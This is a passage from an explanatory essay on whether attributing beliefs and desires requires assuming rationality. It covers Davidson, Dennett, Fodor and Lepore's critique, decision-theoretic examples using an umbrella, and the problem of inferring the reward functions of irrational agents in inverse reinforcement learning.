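# Does attributing beliefs and goals require assuming rationality, and can that assumption recover the goals of inconsistent agents?

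## What does it mean to attribute beliefs and goals to an agent?

Intentional attribution means saying that an agent has a belief, a desire, an intention or some other state of mind that is about something. People do it constantly, as when they say that the neighbour thinks the bins go out on Tuesday or that the dog wants its walk. Since about 1960 philosophers have argued over whether this practice depends on an assumption of rationality. According to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, nobody can credit a creature with beliefs and desires without treating it as largely rational, a claim referred to here as the rationality requirement. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore deny that anyone has shown it to be true. Economists and AI researchers face a related practical problem when they try to infer what people want from what they do, because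 people make mistakes, some of them repeatedly.

Beliefs and desires are "intentional" in a technical sense that has little to do with doing things on purpose. Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) explains this sense by developing an idea of Franz Brentano's. Beliefs and desires can be about things that do not exist or events that never happen. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, whereas he could not have sat in his tub without a tub. Beliefs and desires also depend on how the agent thinks of a thing. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although he was the same man. So an observer who sees only which objects an agent deals with, and how, still has to work out what the agent takes them to be.

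Beliefs and goals each have a content (what the state is about) and a mode (the attitude the agent takes to it). In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig gives the example of a patient who believes that she will get well and also wants to get well. Her two states have the same content but different modes. Explaining an action normally requires both a belief and a goal. "He stepped on the brakes to stop the car" mentions only a goal, and it explains the action only because the listener supplies the belief that the brakes would stop the car.

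### One act, many explanations

Different combinations of belief and desire could explain why a woman leaves her house with an umbrella. The most obvious is that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. She might instead think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet so much that a small chance is enough, or be nearly certain of rain and mind it only a little. She might also expect sunshine and want shade, or believe the umbrella belongs to a colleague and want to return it. Whatever belief an observer attributes to her, some desire would make the act reasonable.

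Decision theory, the formal study of choice, makes this trade-off exact. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz represents the strength of a belief by a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, and the strength of a desire by a number called a utility. Utility here covers everything that matters to the agent, including moral principles. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in the circumstances that would bring it about. On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

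Suppose that carrying the umbrella costs the woman 1 unit of utility whatever the weather, that a soaking costs her 10, and that a dry walk with free hands counts as 0. Her credence in rain is 0.3. Then:

- expected utility of taking it: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1
- expected utility of leaving it: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

She does better by taking it. Write *p* for her credence in rain and *w* for the cost of a soaking, and the general rule is that she should take the umbrella whenever *p* × *w* is greater than 1. The pair 0.3 and 10 passes, but so do 0.9 and 2, or 0.05 and 40. An observer who assumes that she follows the rule, and who knows what the umbrella costs her to carry, learns from her act only that the product is greater than 1. Her credence could be almost anything, provided that her dislike of rain makes up the difference. (The numbers have no absolute meaning. As the Stanford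 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, one can stretch the whole scale or shift its zero point without changing the preferences it represents. A *w* of 10 just means that a soaking is ten times as bad as the nuisance of carrying.)

The observer may also be wrong to assume that she follows the rule. If *p* is 0.3 and *w* is 2, she should leave the umbrella at home, but she might still take it, either out of habit or because she got the comparison wrong. Her act depends on what she believes, what she wants, and how competently she combines the two.

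Here several conflicting attributions fit the evidence equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it doesn't settle whether he bought, for example, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

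There is obviously a fact about what he bought in the fruit case, but some philosophers think there is sometimes no fact about what a person means or believes. A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* considers two incompatible accounts that fit all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does.

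Moore takes the distinction from W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Quine's standard example, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. A translator might write down "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", and pointing and asking cannot distinguish the two, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an extra problem, because the rival translations all remain open even after a scientist has settled on a complete physical theory of the world.

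The same question arises about the umbrella. Intentional realists hold that beliefs and desires are real states whose contents do not depend on any interpreter, so on their view the woman has some definite credence in rain even if nobody could ever discover it. For an interpretivist, what she believes depends on which beliefs a proper interpretation would attribute to her. If two interpretations do equally well by every standard that a proper interpretation has to meet, an interpretivist can accept that no further fact about her determines which is correct.

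### What "assume rationality" can mean

If an action leaves so much open about the agent's beliefs and goals, an interpreter needs a further assumption, usually that the agent is rational. But "rational" doesn't specify what the agent has to get right. Fodor and Lepore distinguish four principles that a defender of the rationality requirement might have in mind, each of which is a claim about what is necessarily true rather than what usually happens.

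- Truth: an attribution must represent the creature's beliefs as mostly true, by the interpreter's lights.
- Coherence: it must represent the beliefs as mostly coherent with one another, again by the interpreter's lights.
- Closure: if it represents the creature as believing something, it must also represent the creature as believing whatever follows from that.
- Probity: creatures with beliefs and desires mostly desire what it would be good for them to have.

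People often use "the principle of charity" to mean truth and coherence together, so that an interpreter must find the agent's beliefs mostly true and consistent. Closure is a much stronger requirement. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has thought of. Fodor and Lepore point out that an argument for truth is automatically an argument for coherence, but not for closure. On their reading, Dennett accepts all four, treating closure as an idealisation.

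Unlike the other requirements, probity concerns what the agent wants rather than how well the agent thinks. Orthodox decision theory has no such requirement, so a woman who enjoys being soaked and leaves her umbrella at home on purpose may be maximising expected utility. When inferring goals, an interpreter who accepts probity knows something about the agent's desires before observing any behaviour, whereas one who accepts only coherence has to infer the desires from the behaviour.

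The rationality assumption is commonly read in three ways, which differ over what kind of claim it is. On the constitutive reading, being largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all. Ludwig's version says that these attitudes can appear only in largely rational patterns, so the standards for how people ought to think also roughly describe how any thinker does think. A system that fell far enough short of those standards would have no beliefs at all, rather than irrational ones. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) contrasts this sort of view with a more modest one, on which requirements such as consistent preferences are just contingent assumptions of some models of deliberation.

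Karl Popper treated the assumption of rationality as a working method. His principle, in *The Rationality Principle* (1967), is that agents act in a way appropriate to their situation. He thought this was plainly false, as anyone can see by watching a flustered driver try to park where there are no spaces. But he recommended that when an explanation of someone's conduct fails, the investigator should keep the principle and blame the account of the person's aims and information. Everyone already knows that people sometimes act inappropriately, so an investigator learns more by finding a mistake about their aims or information. Popper applied this even to a madman, whose actions the investigator tries to understand as adequate given how he wrongly sees his situation. Quine's version of charity is similar. If a translation has the speaker saying many silly things, the translation is probably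 wrong. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that for Quine this is practical advice, which does not make any one translation correct.

On the remaining reading, the assumption of rationality is empirical. Ludwig reports that Carl Hempel held this view and thought the assumption allows people to predict one another. Rationality is then a trait that agents can have to different degrees, and an observer needs evidence for it as for any other trait.

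Suppose the woman carries her umbrella under a cloudless sky, when no rain is forecast and she doesn't need shade. A follower of Popper would look for an unusual belief to explain this, such as one she formed by misreading the forecast. A follower of Hempel can count it as slight evidence against her rationality. Someone who holds the constitutive view can also accept the lapse, because that view only requires her to be largely rational. They would doubt that she has beliefs at all only if nearly everything she did were like this.

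### Rewards, policies and planners

AI researchers describe the same situation in other terms, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out precisely. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. A policy is a complete description of what the agent does in every situation. A planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

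A world with two situations is enough to show how these fit together. Every morning is either grey or clear, and the woman either takes her umbrella or leaves it. Her policy is to take it on both kinds of morning. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| | Grey, take | Grey, leave | Clear, take | Clear, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the shade | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Finds it a burden | 0.5 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |

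An optimal planner picks the action with the higher number in each situation. A habitual planner finds the best action for grey mornings and repeats it every day. If the woman likes the shade, both planners produce the policy she follows. If she finds the umbrella a burden, the optimal planner would have her leave it at home on clear mornings, but the habitual planner still produces her policy. So three of the four combinations of planner and reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann call planner-reward pairs, fit her behaviour.

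An observer who knows the woman's policy can predict everything she will ever do in this small world, but still cannot tell whether she would be grateful or annoyed if a friend reminded her to bring the umbrella on a clear morning. Watching her for longer will not help, because the observer already knows all her behaviour. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. They assume that people choose the best action, or choose it with some random error. If we assume the woman chooses optimally, we conclude that she likes carrying the umbrella in the sun, which is wrong if she carries it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function fits any policy if one assumes nothing about the planner.

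An engineer can avoid the trouble for some purposes by having a machine copy a person's policy and ignore the reward. But the machine will also copy the person's errors, and researchers often want one that does better than the person or can pursue the same goal in a new environment. For that they need to know what the person was trying to achieve.

This framework does not represent beliefs separately. If the woman takes the umbrella because she overestimates the chance of rain, her false belief counts as part of her planner, along with her habits and reasoning errors. The reward function represents what the agent wants, and the planner covers everything else that shapes the agent's behavior, so the division doesn't quite match the philosopher's division between desire and belief.

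The two problems still have the same form. Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out what a speaker believes, desires and means from evidence that presupposes none of these. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, describes a version limited to beliefs and desires, in which the interpreter may know any physical fact about a man called Karl but may not start from any fact about anyone's mental states. An algorithm that receives only a record of behaviour is in a similar position, but with much less physical information. In Davidson's version, the interpreter can find out which sentences a speaker holds true, but Ludwig quotes his remark that holding a sentence true is a "vector of two forces", what the speaker believes and what the sentence means. The interpreter could work out either from the other, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson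 assumed that the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are mostly true and solved for the meanings. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume a planner and solve for the reward function. Both methods use an assumption about how well the agent is doing in place of evidence that the behaviour does not provide.

But the philosophers also ask what would make an attribution correct, while the engineers mostly assume that a correct reward function exists and ask how to find it. If the choice between the shade-lover and the creature of habit is merely underdetermined, one description of the woman is right, and an algorithm may settle on the wrong one. If the choice is indeterminate, there is no right answer, and whoever builds a machine to serve her will need some other reason to prefer one description.

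## Why might attribution require assuming that the agent is rational?

The rationality requirement grew out of a rule for translators. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) says it is absurd to report that some foreign people accept as true a sentence meaning "p and not p", because a translator has to identify their words for "not" and "and" by which sentences they accept and reject. Adding "not" to a sentence they accept should give one they reject, and joining two sentences with "and" should give one they accept only when they accept both. If they agree to what the translator reads as "p and not p", the translator has got at least one of those words wrong. A good translation will therefore represent the speakers as following the translator's own logic.

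Quine offered this as advice for choosing between translations. Davidson read the book in manuscript while Quine was visiting Stanford in 1958–59, as Lepore and Ludwig recount in *Davidson*, and later made the advice a condition for having thoughts at all. Quine's translator only has to pair up sentences that have the same meaning, while Davidson's interpreter has to say what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes and wants, in a way that presents the speaker as a rational agent.

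### Too many unknowns

Davidson had already met a version of the interpreter's problem in experiments on gambling, which he describes in *Hempel on Explaining Action*. Mosteller and Nogee had offered people bets, assumed that they knew the odds, and measured how much they valued various sums of money. Others had offered the same sort of bets, assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount, and measured what they took the odds to be. So the same choices could measure desire or belief, depending on which the experimenter took for granted. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to find both at once, provided that the person's preferences between bets meet certain coherence conditions.

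Language adds a third unknown, the meanings of the speaker's words. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson's interpreter works out these meanings by assuming that the speaker mostly believes and reasons as she does, and by matching his sentences with events around him. If assuming full agreement would make his behaviour look senseless, she attributes a mistake to him.

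But this shows only that an interpreter needs some such assumption to get started. A detective may have to assume that a witness is honest, but the witness may still be lying. To establish the rationality requirement, Davidson has to show that no one could have beliefs without fitting the assumption.

### Why an incoherent pattern contains no beliefs

Davidson's argument depends on what makes a belief the particular belief it is. His example in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) is the belief that it is about to rain. Someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will tend to do something suitable, such as carrying an umbrella. If she also believes that when it rains it pours, she will expect it to pour. If she does none of this, and instead hangs out her washing and is astonished by the first drops, at some point there is no reason left to say she believed it was about to rain. Ludwig makes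 the same point about someone who thinks there is a gun in the desk drawer. He couldn't think so without also believing that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and a good deal else.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A belief or desire has its content because of its relations to other attitudes, to action and to the surroundings.
2. The relations that matter are mostly ones that rationality demands, such as believing what obviously follows and doing what serves one's ends.
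3. So a state that lacked nearly all of these relations would have no particular content.
4. In a wholly incoherent mind, every state would lack nearly all of them.
5. So a wholly incoherent mind would contain no beliefs or desires, and anything that does have them is largely coherent.

The argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. An intentional realist could reject premise 1 by saying that a state is about rain simply because rain causes it, whatever else its owner thinks. One could doubt premise 2 because a creature might regularly make the same mistakes, so that its states formed a stable pattern but not a rational one. Davidson has to say that such a pattern could not give the states content. Fodor and Lepore think that nobody has yet justified claims of this kind.

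Davidson never says how much coherence is enough, and he denies that there is a definite list of principles that every thinker must follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes a weak reading of the requirement, which demands only very basic logical and conceptual connections, from a strong one, on which the interpreter must make the other person agree with her as far as possible, in values as well as beliefs. Both readings rule out mass confusion, but the weak one helps little in working out another person's goals, since a person can respect elementary logic and want almost anything.

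Davidson used similar reasoning against Hempel, who treated rationality as a trait that some people have and others lack. Davidson agreed that such a trait exists, but argued that people without it still act for reasons, and that an observer can't call their reasons bad without first identifying them. She must therefore make sense of much of what a person does before she can diagnose this kind of irrationality.

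### The comparison with length

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, compares attributing attitudes with measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive: if one rod is longer than another, and that one is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Without this rule nobody could even rank objects by length, let alone give them numbers. Measuring also needs a practical test, such as laying two rods side by side to see which sticks out. Write *L*(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is longer than *y*" and *O*(*x*, *y*) for "*x* sticks out beyond *y*". Then:

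- transitivity: if *L*(*x*, *y*) and *L*(*y*, *z*), then *L*(*x*, *z*)
- test: if *O*(*x*, *y*), then *L*(*x*, *y*)

Davidson argues that nobody can attribute a single attitude to a person except within a workable theory of that person's beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions. He compares this to measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive and nothing is longer than itself, so there cannot be three rods where *a* is longer than *b*, *b* is longer than *c*, and *c* is longer than *a*. Someone who seems to find three such rods could give up transitivity, but then she would have no use for the concept of length. She could also decide that the test is a bad one or that the rods are not rigid. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that she must pick one of these answers, because the principles of measurement depend on one another and together partly make up the idea of a rigid physical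 object.

*Mental Events* draws this parallel with attitudes in general, but it is clearest with preference, because decision theory can assign utilities only if preferences are transitive. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson imagines someone choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. This person prefers the large house to the medium one, and the medium to the small, because the extra cost is fairly small each time. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because that saving is big enough to matter.

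Anyone who finds a cycle like this has much the same options as the person with the rods. She can say that preference is not transitive, that the renter's answers are a poor test of what he prefers, or that the alternatives were not the same each time. The renter gives the third explanation. He would choose the large house if offered all three, and he prefers the small to the large only when the medium one is not available. Davidson met the same problem in his experiments with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. A subject might not regard B offered alongside A as the same alternative as B offered alongside C, and his preferences might also change during the session. Decision theory became testable when the experimenters gave "prefers" a clear behavioural meaning, but Davidson calls the theory "palpably false" on that reading.

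Davidson concludes that he should never have asked the renter to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone who has preferences already subscribes to them. A person who violates them is going against his own standards. This argument depends on treating transitivity as part of what preference is, as it is part of what length is. But given a few further assumptions, a single cycle among the rods would make it impossible to rank any object consistently, whereas Davidson allows that people are sometimes inconsistent and still have preferences. The comparison therefore shows at most that preferences must be coherent on the whole.

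### Why beliefs must also be mostly true

Coherent beliefs can still be false. A person whom Descartes's demon deceived about everything around him might reason perfectly. Ludwig therefore divides Davidson's principle of charity into a principle of coherence, which rests on the argument about content, and a principle of correspondence, according to which a speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are mostly true. The case for correspondence goes roughly as follows:

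1. An interpreter could come to understand any speaker from publicly available evidence alone.
2. She could do so only if she were entitled to assume that the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are mostly true.
3. So she is entitled to assume this about any speaker.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, which Davidson defends by arguing that language is by nature a means of communication. Ludwig thinks this supports only a weaker claim, that people could understand a speaker who shared most of their beliefs about the environment. Davidson needs a claim that holds for every speaker and every possible interpreter.

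Davidson also expects an interpreter to find the speaker "a lover of the good", again by the interpreter's own standards. This is close to what Fodor and Lepore call probity. But Davidson thinks an interpreter has to balance all these demands. Several theories of a person may balance them acceptably, and he accepts that there may be no objective grounds for choosing one.

### From rationality to the absence of strict laws

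*Mental Events* uses the rationality requirement to reach a conclusion about science, which is that psychology has no strict laws. A strict law would have no exceptions. Suppose that everyone found so far in a certain brain state has believed that it was about to rain. Then researchers find a woman in that state who plans a picnic, bets on sunshine and leaves her umbrella at home. An interpreter would deny that she expects rain, and the generalisation would have to give way. Davidson's reasoning is roughly this:

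1. An interpreter must always be ready to revise her attributions in order to keep the person's attitudes as a whole reasonable.
2. Physical descriptions answer to different principles, such as those of measurement, and not to this one.
3. A strict law connecting a physical description with a mental one would fix the attribution however the rest of the pattern turned out.
4. So no strict laws connect the physical with the mental.
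5. Physical events constantly affect mental ones, so the mental is not a closed system and has no strict laws of its own either.

Davidson still allows rough generalisations, and thinks people rely on them all the time. He also holds that every cause and its effect fall under some strict law. Since beliefs and decisions cause bodily movements, he infers that each such mental event is also a physical event, and that the law covering it is physical.

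Davidson says he can offer nothing here that deserves to be called a proof. The vulnerable point in his argument is the claim that mental and physical descriptions are governed by different principles, and that this difference rules out strict connections between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why some obvious ways of supporting this claim do not work. It is not enough that each attitude depends on others, because measurements in physics also depend on one another. Indeterminacy is not enough either, and Davidson thought his conclusion would hold without it.

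Jaegwon Kim reconstructed Davidson's argument in terms of necessity. On his version, rational connections between beliefs hold necessarily, whereas physical laws could have been otherwise. If strict laws let a scientist interchange mental and physical terms, she could derive a necessary connection from a law that is not necessary. But this reconstruction relies on strict principles linking one mental state to another, which, according to the encyclopedia, Davidson also rejected.

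### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) arrives at the rationality requirement by considering three ways a player might try to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, she would work out what its circuits will do from their present state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she would follow its program step by step, assuming that it works as its makers intended. Even in 1971, the best machines were too complicated for either method to be practical. So she adopts the intentional stance, assuming that the machine is well designed and asking which move would be most rational given its goals and information.

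People take this stance towards animals too. If a mouse can see a cat by one hole and cheese by another, we know which way it will go. We credit it with the belief that there is a cat on the left, and the belief that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. Yet neither belief tells us anything about where it will run unless we also suppose that it can put the two together. Dennett generalises:

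1. People attribute beliefs and desires in order to predict and explain behaviour.
2. A list of beliefs and desires predicts nothing unless the creature will draw the appropriate conclusions from them and act accordingly.
3. So attributing beliefs and desires is of use only if one also supposes that the creature is rational.

Premise 2 needs the most scrutiny, because an observer who knew exactly how a creature went wrong could predict its behavior without supposing that it reasons well. Dennett considers a creature that follows modus ponens (the rule that takes "if A then B" and "A" to "B") on some subjects but not others. An observer could give it a separate rule for each subject where it gets the inference right. But as she adds such exceptions, her predictions become harder to make, and Dennett says she eventually leaves the intentional stance for the design stance, in which she describes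 how the creature works.

He also doesn't think she can settle on a fixed allowance for error. Suppose that some poor chess players' games contain an average of three illegal moves that neither player notices. They are still playing ordinary chess, but badly, rather than a variant that permits three illegal moves. In the same way, people who miss consequences of their beliefs are falling short of a norm that still applies to them.

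Predictions of this kind do not depend on how the creature is built. Dennett bets that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would make the same bet about any Martians he could talk to. He therefore thinks explanations in terms of belief are empty as psychology, because they assume the intelligence that psychologists are supposed to explain.

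The predictive argument does not require the beliefs to be true. Dennett describes a man who has learnt to press the button under the longer of two pictures. Shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, he will press the button under the line that *seems* longer. An observer who knows about the illusion can predict this by assuming that he acts sensibly on a false belief. So Dennett needs another argument for truth, and he takes it from evolution:

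1. Natural selection favours creatures that respond to their surroundings in ways that meet their needs.
2. Creatures that act on their beliefs will generally respond in such ways only if the beliefs are mostly true.
3. So creatures whose capacity for belief evolved have mostly true beliefs.

The evolutionary argument depends on premise 2, that useful beliefs are mostly true. Even if that is right, the argument covers only creatures that evolved and doesn't show what every believer must be like. Dennett wants that stronger conclusion too. He says that a system for producing false beliefs is conceptually impossible, because a mutation that created such a system would not have produced *beliefs*. This is a claim about the concept of belief, so facts about natural selection can't establish it.

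The appeal to evolution also helps an interpreter infer an agent's goals. An act such as taking an umbrella fits many combinations of belief and desire. Dennett narrows them down by assuming that people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances. An observer on an unfamiliar planet would first work out what the inhabitants need to survive and reproduce, then attribute matching desires to them.

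### What kind of fact is a belief?

Dennett and Davidson agree that whatever has beliefs must be largely rational, but they disagree about what it is to have them. In 1971 Dennett said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. He treated adopting the intentional stance towards a chess computer as a practical decision, and set aside whether the machine really had beliefs. By 1979, as Byrne describes in *Interpretivism*, Dennett had moved to the stronger view that to believe something just is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

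Davidson ties belief to understanding speech. According to Ellis, Davidson calls beliefs "constructs" of a theory of interpretation, but holds that it is objectively true or false that a person has them. Davidson also thinks that only creatures with a language have thoughts, so Dennett's mouse would have none. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, he allows that a computer may contain representations of information and goals, but denies that this alone justifies interpreting it as *having* them.

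Byrne attributes to both Dennett and Davidson the doctrine that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to say so. The doctrine is supposed to be knowable without empirical research. The interpreter may not start out knowing the person's attitudes, since that would make the doctrine trivial. Dennett's interpreter is an ordinary observer who watches the person closely and uses everyday methods perfectly. Davidson's interpreter works more like a scientist. She starts from bare records of which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances, and Byrne thinks she need never meet the speaker.

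The doctrine also has weaker and stronger versions. Byrne's formula requires only that the facts about belief and the interpreter's verdicts always match. Ellis describes a stronger version, on which having a belief *consists in* being interpretable as having it. Byrne distinguishes both from David Lewis's project of explaining how the other facts about a person determine what he believes, rather than how anyone could find out.

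Byrne's examples give interpretivists reason to weaken their claim. In one, a man out walking glimpses a rabbit, shows no sign of it and soon forgets. He believed there was a rabbit ahead, but someone who had watched his every movement would not have known. An interpretivist could instead claim that an ideal interpreter may miss beliefs but never wrongly attributes one. But a man who looks at a cup, says there is a cup and reaches for it may secretly think he is the victim of an illusion and be playing along. To rule that out, the interpreter would have to know what he would have done in other circumstances, and no real observer knows enough about that. The weakest version is only that an ideal interpreter is right whenever she judges that something has a mind. Byrne thinks this would be very hard to refute, but it leaves open what the thing believes or wants.

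Someone could give up interpretivism and keep the rationality requirement. Davidson's argument from content does not involve an interpreter, so it could succeed even if some beliefs were impossible to discover. His argument that beliefs must be mostly true is harder to defend without interpretivism, because it assumes that an interpreter could understand any speaker.

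## Do Fodor and Lepore refute the requirement?

Fodor and Lepore adapted *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* (1993) from a chapter of their 1992 book *Holism*. They mainly target Dennett, attacking his interpretivism as well as the rationality requirement. On their reading, Dennett doubts that beliefs are strictly speaking real because he thinks that attributing them always involves interpretation. He could support this by arguing that the interpreter attributes either the attitudes she would have in the creature's place or the ones the creature ought to have.

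Fodor and Lepore argue only briefly against the idea that interpreters put themselves in the creature's place. Suppose that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means roughly that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say that it's raining. Smith's three-year-old hears him discussing a technical distinction in philosophy, and correctly thinks that Smith has beliefs about it that a child couldn't express. On this analysis the child's thought contradicts itself, because it puts Smith in a state that would make the child say something the child is unable to say. This is a good objection to a theory of what "believes" means, but it doesn't affect the principle of humanity, which is only a rule that interpreters should attribute the attitudes a person would intelligibly have in the agent's situation, including errors.

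Dennett is then left with the claim that an interpreter must represent a creature as having the attitudes it ought to have. Fodor and Lepore find three possible arguments for this, which appeal to evolution, the concept of belief, and what prediction requires.

### Evolution and the concept of belief

Dennett argued that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Fodor and Lepore doubt this, because animals can have useless parts and it isn't obvious that true beliefs are always more advantageous than false ones. Sheep are stupid and they evolved, but nobody infers that selection favoured their stupidity.

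Their main objection is that even if selection made our beliefs mostly true, that is a fact about how we happened to evolve, and it doesn't follow that anything with beliefs must have mostly true ones. They joke that philosophers could otherwise refute scepticism by consulting the fossil record. The objection seems decisive against the evolutionary argument, since the requirement is a claim about every possible believer.

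Fodor and Lepore also think that the appeal to evolution undermines interpretivism, because a creature cannot benefit from beliefs it doesn't really have. Dennett (1993) replies in the same volume, in *Back from the Drawing Board*, by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A low centre of gravity helps stop a sailboat from capsizing, even if someone hesitates to call it real in the way an atom is. He complains that his critics have forced him to choose between saying that beliefs are real in their sense and saying that there are none. Byrne also objects to their use of "interpretivism" for the vague idea that attribution involves some interpretation. An interpretivist in the sense used here can agree that creatures really have beliefs and benefit from them, so the evolutionary objection damages interpretivism much less than it damages the claim that assuming rationality is necessary.

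In later work Dennett suggested that biology involves interpretation, because saying what an organ is for means treating "Mother Nature" as having had reasons. Fodor and Lepore reply with the example of forests, which stop topsoil from washing away. They argue that telling a story in which the Tree Fairy thwarts Father Erosion doesn't affect whether ecology supports the claim that forests are for preventing erosion. Dennett answers that he was explaining his view, not trying to prove it. He thinks biologists who say that wings are for flying do cite reasons, though nobody had those reasons. But even if he is right about wings, it wouldn't follow that every believer has mostly true beliefs.

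Dennett had also said that a system for producing false beliefs is conceptually impossible, so perhaps the word "belief" doesn't apply to a set of mostly false states. Fodor and Lepore answer this by inventing the shmelief. A shmelief plays the same role in a creature's mental life as a belief, feels the same if beliefs feel like anything, and is true or false under the same conditions. The only difference is that the concept of a shmelief doesn't guarantee that a creature's shmeliefs are mostly true. A law of nature might still make them mostly true, and then they would be very hard to tell from beliefs.

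If the definition of "belief" does contain this guarantee, and most of what people think turns out to be false, then people have no beliefs. But they still have shmeliefs about the rain, and they still take umbrellas because of them. To rule this out, Dennett would have to show that a state cannot be *about* anything unless it belongs to a mostly true or mostly rational set, and the definition of "belief" alone cannot show that.

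Davidson doesn't rely on a definition, so the reply has less force against him. He holds that a state gets its content from its largely rational relations to other states, and he would deny that a wholly incoherent creature's shmeliefs could have truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore stipulate that shmeliefs have them. This is easy to accept for shmeliefs that are merely false, because a creature in misleading surroundings could reason from them and act on them just as people do with beliefs. But if a creature drew no sensible conclusions from its shmeliefs and never acted suitably on them, those states would play a very different role from beliefs and would no longer fit the description of a shmelief. So the example is stronger against the truth principle than against the coherence principle.

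### How much rationality does prediction need?

Dennett's predictive argument was that a list of someone's beliefs predicts nothing unless the person also believes what follows from them. Fodor and Lepore point out that a much weaker assumption would be enough. If people who believe "p" and "if p then q" also believed "q" 87 percent of the time, an observer who knew that someone had the first two beliefs could predict the third with 87 percent accuracy.

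Accuracy does fall when a prediction depends on several inferences in a row. If each inference independently succeeds with probability 0.87, a chain of five succeeds with probability 0.87⁵, or about 0.50. This is still far from the complete loss of predictive power that Dennett warned of. The example refutes the closure principle as a condition on prediction.

The 87 percent figure does not refute the rationality requirement, because people who draw the right conclusion that often are largely rational in this respect. Fodor and Lepore instead use it to argue that if people reason well enough for prediction to work, the assumption that they do so is true rather than a useful fiction. The assumption therefore doesn't support the idea that attributing beliefs is less than fully factual.

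Dennett objects that the 87 percent figure assumes an observer can find out what someone believes one belief at a time. He imagines a 999-page true-false questionnaire on which some people mark "p" and "if p then q" as true, but mark "q" as false 13 percent of the time. Dennett says someone should then go over the sentences with them. If a person stuck to these answers, he thinks there could be no better evidence that the person had misunderstood one of the sentences, and so had never believed what he marked. Dennett calls this the Quinian circle, in which evidence that someone failed to draw an obvious conclusion is also evidence against attributing the premises to him.

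Dennett doesn't think that looking inside the head would remove the need to assume rationality. Fodor believes that people think in an inner code, and scientists might one day find sentences of this code stored in something like a "belief box". They would still have to translate the code and show that the box held beliefs rather than memorised sentences. Dennett argues that they could do neither without assuming that the person uses the stored sentences more or less rationally.

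The circle is a serious problem for attributing persistent, gross illogic, but much less of one for attributing ordinary slips. Many of the people who marked "q" as false would presumably correct themselves when someone pointed out the mistake, which suggests that they had understood the sentences but reasoned carelessly. An interpreter can therefore discover errors, and even count them, so long as the person's other answers are coherent. This supports a weak form of the requirement, which sets no precise limit on how often people may go wrong.

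### Knight forks, the moon and the newsboy

Fodor and Lepore also argue that some predictions about what people think and do require no assumption of rationality. The observer needs only an intentional law, a reliable generalisation that connects one intentional state with another or with behaviour. If state A regularly leads to state B, someone who knows that a creature is in A can predict B, whether or not it is rational to go from A to B. They give three examples.

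In a knight fork, a chess knight attacks two pieces at once, so the other player can usually save only one. Some players fall for it repeatedly. Their opponents don't know what is wrong with these players' planning, or how much is wrong. According to Fodor and Lepore, the opponents need to know only that the weakness is reliable.

But calling this a weakness assumes that the player knows how a knight moves, wants to keep his pieces, and is trying to win. An uncle letting his niece beat him, or a toddler pushing the pieces about, may walk into the same fork without falling for anything. The opponent credits the player with these goals and this knowledge because most of his moves make sense as attempts to win. She may also need these assumptions to predict which bad move he will make. If she offers him a pawn as bait, she expects him to take it because taking a free pawn is sensible for someone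 who hasn't noticed the fork.

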